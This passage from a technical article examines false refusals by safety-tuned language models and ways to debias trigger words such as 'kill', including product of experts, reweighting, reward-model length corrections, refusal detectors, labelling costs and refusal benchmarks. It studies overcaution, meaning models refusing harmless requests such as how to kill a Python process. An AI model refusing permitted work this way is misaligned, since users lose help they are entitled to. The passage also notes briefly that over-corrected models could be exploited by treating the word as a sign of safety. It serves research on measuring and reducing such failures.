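| Balanced by deleting examples | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Product of experts | 4.2 | 42.9 |
| Worst-group training | 4.7 | 14.7 |

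Joshi and colleagues conclude that debiasing makes irrelevant features fade but leaves necessary ones in place. How much irrelevant features fade depends on the method, since the product of experts barely reduced the score for punctuation and a related reweighting method raised it slightly, to 48.5. The finding about necessary features is more useful here, because it means that detecting "kill" in the internal state of a debiased model doesn't show that debiasing failed.

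Errors on contrast pairs may also have causes other than the shortcut. On pairs with many shared words but no entailment, RoBERTa-large was right 56.2% of the time on HANS and 93.6% on MultiNLI. The HANS examples use grammar that is rare in MultiNLI, so part of the difference comes from the grammar rather than the shortcut. Similarly, a model may refuse "How do I kill a zombie process?" because it has not learned what a zombie process is, rather than because of the word "kill".

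### The same word in training and in deployment

How much influence a word should have depends on the requests the model will receive. Suppose the model from the running example receives 100,000 requests, 500 of them harmful. The trigger word occurs in 50 of the harmful requests and 950 of the harmless ones. These numbers, like the corpus, are invented.

| | Training corpus | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
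| Share of all requests that are harmful | 20% | 0.5% |
| Share of harmful requests with the word | 30% | 10% |
| Share of harmless requests with the word | 0.5% | 0.95% |
| Factor by which the word multiplies the odds of harm | 60 | 10.5 |
| Share of requests with the word that are harmful | 94% | 5% |

The lower base rate shifts every request by the same factor, so a developer can correct for it by moving the refusal threshold. The change from 60 to 10.5 affects only requests with the word, so a single threshold for all requests can't correct it.

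The next table shows what happens if the model ignores the word, gives it the right strength, or keeps the strength it learned in training. The table uses the deployment base rate and assumes, as the product of experts does, that the word and the rest of the request are independent given the harm label.

| What the rest of the request does to the odds of harm | Word ignored | Factor of 10.5 | Factor of 60 |
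|---|---|---|---|
| Divides them by 10 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 3% |
| Leaves them unchanged | 0.5% | 5% | 23% |
| Multiplies them by 20 | 9% | 51% | 86% |

Suppose the developer wants to refuse any request with at least a 20% chance of harm. A model that ignores the trigger word answers the request in the last row, which is more likely harmful than not, while a model that treats the word as being as strong a sign of harm as it was in training refuses the request in the middle row, which is harmless 95% of the time.

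A product of experts at full strength produces a model that ignores the word. To keep part of its influence, the developer can scale the shortcut-only model's contribution by a number γ between 0 and 1:

combined prediction = softmax(log p + γ · (log b − log P(c)))

The main model then has to supply whatever the scaled term leaves out, so it learns to multiply the odds by 60^(1 − γ) when the word is present. Setting this equal to 10.5 gives

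γ = 1 − log 10.5 / log 60 ≈ 0.43

The scaling must also cover the class prior. If the developer scales log b but subtracts log P(c) in full, the word keeps a factor of only 4.7. Even the correct formula is slightly off for requests without the word, multiplying their odds by 0.82 instead of 0.91.

Adding about 195 new harmless prompts that contain the word can also reduce the factor from 60 to 10.5, while removing the association completely would take 3,370. Giving each of the 40 existing harmless prompts that contain it a weight of 5.9 would have the same effect on the odds as adding the 195.

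Even if someone labelled all 100,000 requests without error, the true factor could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 14 instead of the estimated 10.5, which puts γ between 0.36 and 0.49. The choice is still useful because any value in that range is much closer to right than 0 or 1.

The independence assumption is a bigger problem, because "kill" is stronger evidence of harm next to "neighbour" than next to "process", and the factor of 10.5 is only the average. A product of experts removes the same amount of influence from every request. With enough examples, the main model can still learn that "kill my neighbour" is harmful, so removing the word's average effect does less damage there than you would expect from the table, but the same amount is too much for requests about processes.

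### When a shortcut works only in some contexts

Clark and colleagues built a test for this situation. In 80% of their training examples, they started the second sentence with a token that matched the correct label 90% of the time and ended it with a "0". In the other 20%, the first token was random and the last was a "1". The shortcut-only model received only the first token, while the main model could also use the last token to tell when the first was random.

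In the test data the first token was always random, so the class it indicated should have received a probability of 33% on average. When the last token was "1", the plain product of experts gave that class only 22.5%. During training, the main model had learned to detect when the shortcut-only model was probably wrong and to cancel its prediction. At test time the shortcut-only model's prediction was absent, so the main model's correction pushed the probability below 33%.

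The learned-mixin gave the class 34.5%. Its trust factor g(x) was about 1.9 when the shortcut was reliable and almost zero when it wasn't, so the main model had nothing to cancel. Its accuracy without the shortcut was 75.8%, compared with 71.9% for the product and 63.2% for ordinary training. A model trained on random tokens from the start reached 78.9%.

The programming requests in a refusal corpus could produce the same error. Suppose that 2% of them are harmful, whether or not they contain the trigger word. When the word is present, the shortcut-only model multiplies the odds of harm by 60, so the main model has to predict a 0.03% chance of harm to bring the combined prediction back to 2%. The main model will then treat "kill" as a sign of safety whenever a request seems to be about programming, which someone with bad intentions could exploit. With γ at 0.43, the main model's prediction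 is about 0.35%, which is still too low.

### A length correction that favoured refusals

Reward models tend to prefer long responses. Like a trigger word, length is a partly valid sign, because a useful answer to a harmless question is usually longer than a refusal. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reports what happens when a correction overlooks this.

A reward model with 9 billion parameters, trained on 74,508 pairs of responses, was evaluated on RM-Bench. This benchmark tests whether a reward model scores the correct response above the wrong one when the two differ in length and formatting. The correct response is longer or more formatted on the Easy part, the two responses match in style on the Normal part, and the wrong response is longer or more formatted on the Hard part. The reward model scored 87.6% on Easy and 42.4% on Hard.

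Their method, patterning, gives every training pair its own weight. They made many small random changes to the trained model and recorded how the loss on each pair varied with the loss on each part of the benchmark. From this they estimated how giving a pair more weight would affect each part, and solved for weights that should worsen performance on Easy and improve it on Hard. About 5% of the weights were negative. For those pairs, they swapped the preferred and rejected responses, then retrained the reward model from scratch.

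Accuracy on Hard rose by 14.2 points while the overall score barely changed. But RM-Bench contains 157 harmless prompts that look alarming, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game, where the correct response is an answer, not a refusal. On the Easy version of these prompts, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

The reward model could still detect harm. For prompts that deserve a refusal, its average over the three parts fell only from 98.2% to 97.3%. But it now often scored a refusal above a good answer. A language model trained on its scores would probably refuse more harmless requests, though Wang and colleagues did not train one.

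They traced most of the loss to a small class of training pairs. In 2,112 pairs, the rejected response was a refusal and the preferred one was an answer more than twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs, and 27% of them had negative weights, which taught the model to prefer the refusal in those cases. Length explains only part of the low average, since pairs with a similar difference in length but no rejected refusal had an average weight of 0.56. Nearly all of the 2,112 pairs came from the harmless half of WildGuard's data, and they play the same role as the 40 harmless trigger-word prompts in the running example.

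To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues reset the 2,112 weights to 1, left all the others alone and trained once more.

| Accuracy | Before correction | After correction | 2,112 weights reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless alarming prompts, Easy | 96.3% | 52.2% | 83.0% |
| Harmless alarming prompts, Normal | 92.2% | 75.4% | 87.7% |
| Harmless alarming prompts, Hard | 74.9% | 89.1% | 92.8% |
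| All of RM-Bench, Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | 76.7% |
| All of RM-Bench, Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | 57.0% |

Wang and colleagues say that the reset removed about two thirds of the damage. This is fair for the Easy prompts, but over all three parts, average accuracy on the harmless alarming prompts fell from 87.8% to 72.2% with the correction and returned to 87.8% after the reset. A gain on Hard offsets the remaining loss on Easy, as one would expect from a model that relies less on length. The reset affected under 3% of the training pairs and did not reduce the gain on Hard.

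A cruder correction, which weighted pairs by the difference in length alone, did far more damage. It raised Hard to 72.0% but lowered Easy to 46.3%, so the reward model had begun to prefer short responses. That comparison used a single run at an untuned strength, so a gentler version might do better.

With separate targets for each subject and for the two kinds of safety prompt, the Easy score fell by only 1.7 points on the harmless alarming prompts, and the overall gain on Hard was 10.2 points. However, accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, fell by 4.3 points instead of 1.4.

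The team took both the targets and most of the evidence of success in these experiments from RM-Bench, and also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the settings. This weakens the claims about debiasing in general. It matters less for the reset, which compares two training runs that differ only in the weights of one class of pairs.

### Choosing how much to correct

If the developer has labelled requests from deployment, the easiest remedy is to scale the correction down. But this applies the same strength everywhere, so it reduces errors in particular contexts without removing them. Wang and colleagues also tried a milder target. In a single run, it raised Hard by 10.8 points, but accuracy on the Easy version of the harmless alarming prompts still fell by 24.9 points. Resetting the 2,112 weights raised Hard by more, with about half that loss on Easy. The milder run also used a different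 balance between the targets, so strength may not explain the whole difference.

Learned trust adapts to the context, as it must for programming requests. But the learned-mixin learns from the training corpus, where the word multiplies the odds by 60, and it can't tell from that corpus that the factor will be 10.5 in use. The entropy penalty can also raise g too much. In the reading-comprehension test where g had averaged 0.13, the penalty raised the average to 5.16. Clark and colleagues attribute the high value to a very weak shortcut-only model, whose output the main model could safely scale up. A trigger-word classifier isn't weak, and any g above 1 would remove more than the word's whole influence. A developer could cap g at 1 or pull it towards a value like 0.43, but no published work seems to have tested either.

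Another approach sets the intended influence directly. Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, give the example of a film review that contains "8/10". The rating can mislead a classifier if the review is otherwise negative, but it helps when the text is ambiguous. They estimate the feature's true effect τ, the average change in the label when the feature is added and the rest of the text stays the same. One version of their method then adds a penalty to the loss:

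λ · (f(text with the feature) − f(text without it) − τ)²

Here f is the classifier's prediction and λ sets the strength. Setting τ to zero removes the feature's effect. A second version creates training examples by adding or removing the feature and uses τ to label them. Bansal and Sharma report higher accuracy than with ordinary training on toxic comments and film reviews, both overall and on examples that break the correlation.

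τ is hard to estimate. Common estimators divide by the probability that the feature occurs in a given text, which can be close to zero. Bansal and Sharma give the example of "kill" in a text about a happy event, and they use an estimator that avoids the division. *Causal Effect Regularization* (2023) describes a method that also adjusts a classifier's reliance on each attribute to that attribute's estimated effect, and warns that the estimates become unreliable when the misleading correlation is strong. A trigger word with 15 harmful uses for every harmless one would be a difficult case.

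A single τ also hides differences between contexts. If inserting "kill" makes 30 out of 100 requests harmful, τ is 0.3, and the penalty pulls the word's effect towards 0.3 in every request. The correct effect is 1 for the 30 requests that become harmful and 0 for the other 70. The developer could estimate separate values of τ for requests about people, animals and software if each group has enough examples.

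The reset experiment gives exempting a group the best evidence of any option, but someone first has to know which group to protect. Wang and colleagues identified the group after they saw the damage, by searching for stock refusal phrases. A correction against length or format clearly needs to protect harmless prompts that look alarming and have a good answer. A correction against trigger words would need to protect openly harmful prompts such as "How do I kill my neighbour?", which reweighting reduces to a weight of 0.06. If the developer restores full weight to 100 of the 600 harmful prompts with the word, the odds of refusal among all prompts with the word rise from even to 3.5 to 1. An exemption therefore also corrects at partial strength, with the advantage that people choose where the word keeps its influence.

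All of these remedies rely on accurate harm labels. If annotators react to the word themselves and mark 25 of the 950 harmless deployment requests as harmful, the estimated factor rises from 10.5 to 15.4 and γ falls from 0.43 to 0.33. The model would then keep too much of the word's influence. Bansal and Sharma suggest detecting such annotator bias by comparing a word's estimated effect with what people know about its meaning. For trigger words, the most informative requests to recheck are those where replacing the word with a neutral synonym leaves the meaning unchanged, as in "stop a Python process". If the two versions have different harm labels, at least one label is wrong.

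## Labelling costs and checks before training

Every design needs harm labels because they are the training target. Refusal labels serve only to measure the model before and after training. The other labels needed depend on the design.

| Design | Harm label | Trigger label | Harm category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-only classifier | Every training prompt | Text search | Not needed |
| Last-message or other restricted model | Every training prompt | Only for testing | Not needed |
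| Moderation score instead of harm labels | A sample for each trigger word | Text search | Not needed |
| Four groups (trigger word and harm) | Every training and validation prompt | Text search | Only for testing |
| Forty groups (the same, split by ten topics) | Every training and validation prompt | Text search | Every training and validation prompt |

A text search costs almost nothing. Labels for refusal, harm and category have to come from people or models, and both make errors.

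### Detecting refusals

*Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) compared two automatic refusal detectors with human labels on the responses to 50 harmful instructions. Matching stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" agreed with the human labels 68% of the time, and a safety model agreed 86%. Phrase matching never mistook an answer for a refusal, but it found only 36% of the refusals. The safety model recognised 84% of the refusals and 88% of the answers. These figures imply 25 responses of each kind, so the 84% is 21 out of 25, and the true rate could plausibly be between 65% and 94%.

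Errors of this size distort a measured refusal rate. If r is the true rate, a detector reports

reported rate = r · (share of refusals found) + (1 − r) · (share of answers mistaken for refusals)

| True refusal rate | Reported by phrase matching | Reported by the safety model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8% | 15.6% |
| 20% | 7.2% | 26.4% |
| 60% | 21.6% | 55.2% |

When refusals are rare, the detector with the better overall accuracy gives the worse estimate. A developer who knows both error rates can solve the equation for r, but only if the rates were measured on the same kind of prompt. The safety model's rates probably don't carry over to harmless prompts, because models of this type usually classify whether a response is safe. A safe response to a harmful instruction is usually a refusal, but an answer and a refusal to a harmless prompt are both safe, so the classification can't be used to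 tell them apart.

Phrase matching worked better on older chat models. Cui and colleagues found that its results differed from GPT-4's by only 2.4% for one version of GPT-3.5 and 1.2% for Llama 3. But on the harmless XSTest prompts, Röttger and colleagues found that phrase matching counted too few refusals for some models and too many for others. Human annotators counted full or partial refusals in 59.6% of Llama 2's responses, phrase matching in 48.4%, and GPT-4 as a judge in 36%. For GPT-4's own responses, the figures were 8.4%, 13.2% and 6.4%. Both automatic methods correctly identified the most and least cautious models, so they are more reliable for comparing very different models than for measuring a small improvement. A judge model can also refuse to classify responses, as GPT-4 did with 11 of the most harmful ones.

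People are much more reliable here. The XSTest annotators agreed on 93.8 to 98.4% of responses, depending on the model (Fleiss' kappa 0.89 to 0.97). A small classifier trained on human labels can also do well. Reuter and Schulze's BERT classifier was 96.5% accurate, and logistic regression on the same labels reached 90.6%. But such a classifier learns how one model refuses and may fail on another model's refusals.

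Detectors are least reliable when training changes the wording of refusals. A model tuned on the explanations that Kim and Kim recommend rarely uses a stock phrase, so phrase matching would find almost no false refusals even if the model declined as often as before. The developer should therefore hand-label a sample of the model's responses from before training and another from after.

### Reasons for refusing

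Some refusals have nothing to do with harm. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) divides refusals into 16 categories under two headings, "should not" (such as refusing to help someone make a counterfeit ID) and "cannot" (such as being unable to fix an error in a program that the user forgot to include). Counting the Second example as a false refusal would wrongly attribute it to safety tuning, when the cause is the missing program.

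Four annotators independently sorted 501 refusals into these categories. Krippendorff's alpha for pairs of annotators ranged from 0.42 to 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. All four chose the same single category for 27% of the refusals. GPT-4o matched the majority's choice 51% of the time, and a logistic regression on text embeddings matched it 52%. The sample favoured unusual refusals, which probably lowered these figures, and many responses gave no reason for refusing. For work on false refusals, the division between "cannot" and "should not" is enough, and people probably agree on it more often than on 16 categories.

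### Agreement on harm

Harm is harder to label than refusal, and WildGuard's annotators agreed on it with a kappa of only 0.55. Training annotators helps. In OR-Bench, researchers who knew the guidelines well labelled 94% of the prompts correctly, about the same as a vote of three large models (93%). They passed 8% of the toxic prompts as safe, compared with 16% for the models. Cui and colleagues found that ordinary workers did worse because many of the prompts require specialist knowledge.

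Labellers sometimes disagree because the request itself is ambiguous. A request for help exploiting a buffer overflow, a type of software flaw, may come from a student or a criminal, and even a careful labeller cannot tell which. Such prompts fit badly into a scheme with only two responses.

### When the model gives a partial answer

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5. Its main example is two requests for the same technical details about remotely igniting a pyrogen, a material common in fireworks. OpenAI's earlier model o3, which was trained to either answer or refuse, fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the more suspicious-sounding one.

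The new method allows three responses: a full answer, a partial answer that stays general and leaves out dangerous details, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

reward = helpfulness · safety

where both scores lie between 0 and 1. A flat refusal to explain how to kill a Python process is perfectly safe but unhelpful, so its reward is close to zero. In principle, this discourages false refusals without any trigger labels. It could still fail if the model that scores safety is itself sensitive to the word "kill".

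In a controlled comparison on prompts about illicit behaviour, human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's responses as safe, compared with 87% for a model trained to refuse. They found the new model's response more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. OpenAI was evaluating its own method, although the reviewers did not know which model wrote which response. The comparison is also weak evidence about false refusals, because in the automatic grading helpfulness rose only slightly for benign prompts. It rose by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts, where the new model offered useful suggestions with its refusal instead of refusing flatly.

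Developers can expect more responses that offer explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals, since *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that trains models to give them. Existing benchmarks score these responses in different ways. Röttger and colleagues count a response as a full refusal if it only suggests something else, such as decorating a piñata instead of smashing it. *FalseReject* has a second score that also accepts safe partial answers, whether the prompt is harmless or harmful. On its harmless test prompts, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 87.5% for compliance and 99.7% when partial answers also counted. Most of its apparent false refusals therefore seem to have been partial answers.

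The refusal label thus needs at least three values: refusal, partial answer and full answer. If developers want to train the model to choose between them, the harm label needs three values too, for example benign, dual-use and malicious. A product of experts can handle three classes, but the shortcut-only model must then estimate a probability for each. Combining three harm values with the presence or absence of the trigger word gives six groups instead of four, or 60 instead of 40 with ten topics. The middle class is also the hardest for people to label. Yuan and colleagues say that intent can be subjective and that their automatic classifier labelled some arguably dual-use prompts as malicious.

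### How many labels are enough

The number of labels needed to estimate a rate p to within a margin m is

n = 1.96² · p · (1 − p) / m²

for 95% confidence, assuming a random sample.

| Expected rate | Margin | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 points | 97 |
| 50% | 5 points | 385 |
| 20% | 5 points | 246 |
| 5% | 2 points | 457 |
| 5% | 1 point | 1,825 |

About 400 labels are therefore enough for a false-refusal rate near 50%. A low rate usually requires a narrower margin, because 5% give or take 5 points could be anywhere from 0% to 10%, and the number of labels needed rises quickly as the margin narrows. More labels reduce only the sampling error. A detector that misses two thirds of the refusals will miss about two thirds in a larger sample as well.

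When a sample of n items contains no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/n. In the running example, a moderation classifier had to miss no more than about 0.5% of the harmful trigger-word prompts to produce a usable harmless group. Confirming that rate takes about 600 harmful prompts with no misses. The corpus contains only 600, so the developer may as well read them all.

Splitting the data into more groups multiplies the work.

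| | Four groups | Forty groups |
|---|---|---|
| Test labels, 10-point margin in every group | 388 | 3,880 |
| Test labels, 5-point margin in every group | 1,540 | 15,400 |
| Extra category labels for the training corpus | 0 | 10,000 |
| Harmless trigger-word prompts per relevant group | 40 | 4 |

With forty groups, the more precise test would need more labels than the whole training corpus. A plan that needs fewer labels is to measure the four groups to within 5 points and check the ten topics to within 10 points, only among harmless trigger-word prompts. The harmless trigger-word group then needs 970 test prompts instead of 385, and the other three groups stay the same size.

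The number of requests to label also depends on where the test prompts come from. In the deployment example, 950 of 100,000 requests are harmless and contain the trigger word. Finding 385 of them in a random sample would mean reading about 40,500 requests, but searching for the word first cuts this to about 405. No word search can pick out the harmful requests that lack the trigger word. These make up 450 of the other 99,000 requests, so collecting 385 at random would take roughly 85,000 labels. A developer will have to take them from existing sets of harmful prompts or preselect requests with a moderation classifier, but preselection leaves out the harmful requests that the classifier misses.

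### What the labels cost

Automatic labels are cheap. Von Recum and colleagues estimated in 2024 that labelling 1,000 refusals with GPT-4o cost about $10, using a long prompt with examples of each category. Their own classifier cost about half a cent per 1,000 on a rented graphics processor. Labelling all 10,000 responses in the running example would therefore cost about $100 with GPT-4o or 5 cents with the classifier.

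Researchers rarely publish what human labels cost or how many hours they take. Von Recum and colleagues say their datasets are small partly because manual labelling takes time, but they don't give hours. To save time, they had GPT-4o suggest a category for each of 8,650 refusals and asked one person to check it. This is faster than labelling without suggestions, but annotators may accept a plausible suggestion too readily, so people who haven't seen the model's labels should label a sample.

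If each label takes about a minute, two people would need about 21 hours in total to read and label all 640 trigger-word prompts in the running example. Labelling test sets large enough for a 5-point margin of error would take them a total of about 51 hours for four groups and 513 for forty. Dual-use questions about biology or computer security would take longer and require expensive specialists.

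### What the public test sets can measure

Three public test sets can replace part of this work. The last row of the table gives average refusal rates that *FalseReject* measured in 2025 on one set of models.

| | XSTest | OR-Bench | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless test prompts | 250 | 80,000, including about 1,000 hard ones | About 1,100 |
| Harmful test prompts | 200, matched to the harmless ones | About 600, not matched | None |
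| Origin | Written by hand | Harmful prompts rewritten by a language model | Written by language models, checked by people |
| Average refusal rate | 12.1% | 6.2% | 40.5% |

**XSTest** is the only one of the three built from contrast pairs. In six of its ten prompt types, each harmless question has its own harmful counterpart. In the other four, which cover discrimination and privacy, two harmless questions share a harmful counterpart. This makes it suitable for testing whether a model can tell two uses of a word apart. But all its prompts are single English questions, and each type has only 25 harmless ones, so one refusal changes that type's rate by 4 percentage points. The current models in *Door-in-the-Face Requests* refused only one to seven of the harmless prompts, which leaves almost no room to show an improvement. Röttger and colleagues warn that passing XSTest doesn't prove that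 a model is well calibrated, although failing it does reveal a weakness.

**OR-Bench** is large enough to supply many prompts for each common trigger word. Its harmful prompts are rewrites that failed the moderation vote, so they resemble the harmless ones in style and allow a fairer comparison than openly harmful requests would. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their selection of the hard subset inflates refusal rates. Their published scores on that subset range from 3.0% for Llama-3.1-70B to 99.8% for Claude 2.1, but their scores are now mostly of historical interest.

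**FalseReject** still challenges current models, which refused up to 45% of its prompts. One language model wrote prompts that sound dangerous, and another judged whether they were. A prompt stayed in the dataset only if at least one model in a test pool refused it and a final check found it harmless. People then selected test prompts that could be answered safely given enough context, so a cautious partial answer may be reasonable for some of them. The test set covers 44 categories with an average of only 25 prompts each. A model that answers everything would get a perfect compliance score, so a developer has to pair the test set with a set of harmful prompts.

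None of the three is sorted by trigger word. A developer can sort the harmless prompts by searching them for words on their own list. The harmful OR-Bench prompts that contain no listed word are a starting point for the hardest group to collect.

### Testing the shortcut-only model

The developer should start with the check that takes the least effort. Before training the main model, they compare the shortcut-only model's predictions with the harm labels, using prompts from folds it did not train on. The shortcut-only model should be more accurate than a model that always picks the more common label. In the running example, its accuracy is 85.6%, against 80% for always picking the more common label. If it does no better, as with Zhou and colleagues' list of neutral identity terms, it has captured too little for debiasing to remove.

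The next test uses contrast pairs and counts how often the harmful request gets the higher score, with ties counting as half. A word-only classifier should tie on most pairs and end up near 50%. Chance alone can produce results from 43 to 57% with 200 pairs and from about 30 to 70% with 25, so a handful of pairs per word is weak evidence. If a word-only classifier ends up well above the chance range, its word list probably contains words such as "person", which distinguish killing a person from killing a process. Removing them should bring the result down.

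### Reading the rarest group

The harmless prompts with a trigger word come next, because errors there affect training most. If one expert reads all 640 trigger-word prompts and makes errors at the rates from OR-Bench, the expert will label 38 of the 40 harmless prompts as harmless, but also 48 of the 600 harmful ones. More than half of these 86 prompts would be mislabelled. A second expert then reads only those 86. If the two experts make their errors independently, about 36 harmless and four harmful prompts remain, an error rate of roughly 10%. This takes 726 labels, compared with 1,280 if both experts read everything.

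Two experts tend to mislabel the same ambiguous prompts, so they should discuss the last 40 or so together. The OR-Bench prompts were borderline cases, though, and openly harmful requests are easier to recognise. The readers can also note the subject of each harmless prompt. If nearly all of these prompts concern programming, the group needs new ones on other subjects before training starts.

### A pilot run

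A short training run on a small model or part of the data shows whether the correction works. The most informative results are the separate refusal rates for harmless prompts with trigger words and for harmful prompts without them. The next table shows invented results from such a run.

| | Harmless, with trigger | Harmful, without trigger | Harmful, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 90% | 99% |
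| Model refuses less overall | 30% | 70% | 92% |
| Model relies less on the word | 30% | 90% | 97% |
| Model treats the word as a sign of safety | 10% | 92% | 65% |

The second and third rows have the same false-refusal rate, but only the third is a success. The last row has the fewest false refusals but is the most dangerous, so the refusal rate on harmful prompts with the trigger word belongs in the report too.

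Models that refuse fewer safe prompts often refuse fewer toxic ones too. Across the 32 models that Cui and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between the two refusal rates was 0.89. For example, GPT-3.5-turbo's refusal rate on the hard OR-Bench subset fell from 57.4% to 12.7% between the March 2023 and January 2024 versions, but the later version refused only 62% of the toxic prompts.

With 385 prompts in a group, the margin of error is up to 5 points for each rate and up to 7 for the difference between two models tested on separate samples. Running both models on the same prompts usually narrows this. The system prompt must also stay the same. When Cui and colleagues told GPT-3.5-turbo to be both helpful and safe, it refused about 55% more of the harmless prompts, and a change that large would hide most effects of training. Temperature, which controls how random the output is, had little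 effect on the two models they checked.

### Comparison with added data

Debiasing should also beat the simpler remedy that Xue and colleagues used, which is to add closely matched harmless prompts. A fair comparison gives both methods the same starting model, number of training steps and hours of human work, since time spent checking group labels could otherwise go into writing prompts. Each method also needs several runs with different random seeds, because the gains from debiasing have sometimes been smaller than the variation between runs.

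The test prompts must not come from the procedure that produced the added data. *FalseReject* offers about 15,000 training prompts with responses, so it is an easy source of harmless examples, but its test prompts come from the same pipeline. A model trained on this data could learn the pipeline's style and score well on those test prompts without handling trigger words any better elsewhere. Real requests that contain the trigger word are a better test. If debiasing and added data do equally well on these requests for all the groups from the pilot run, added data is the better choice, because it doesn't require calibrating a shortcut-only model or tuning group weights.
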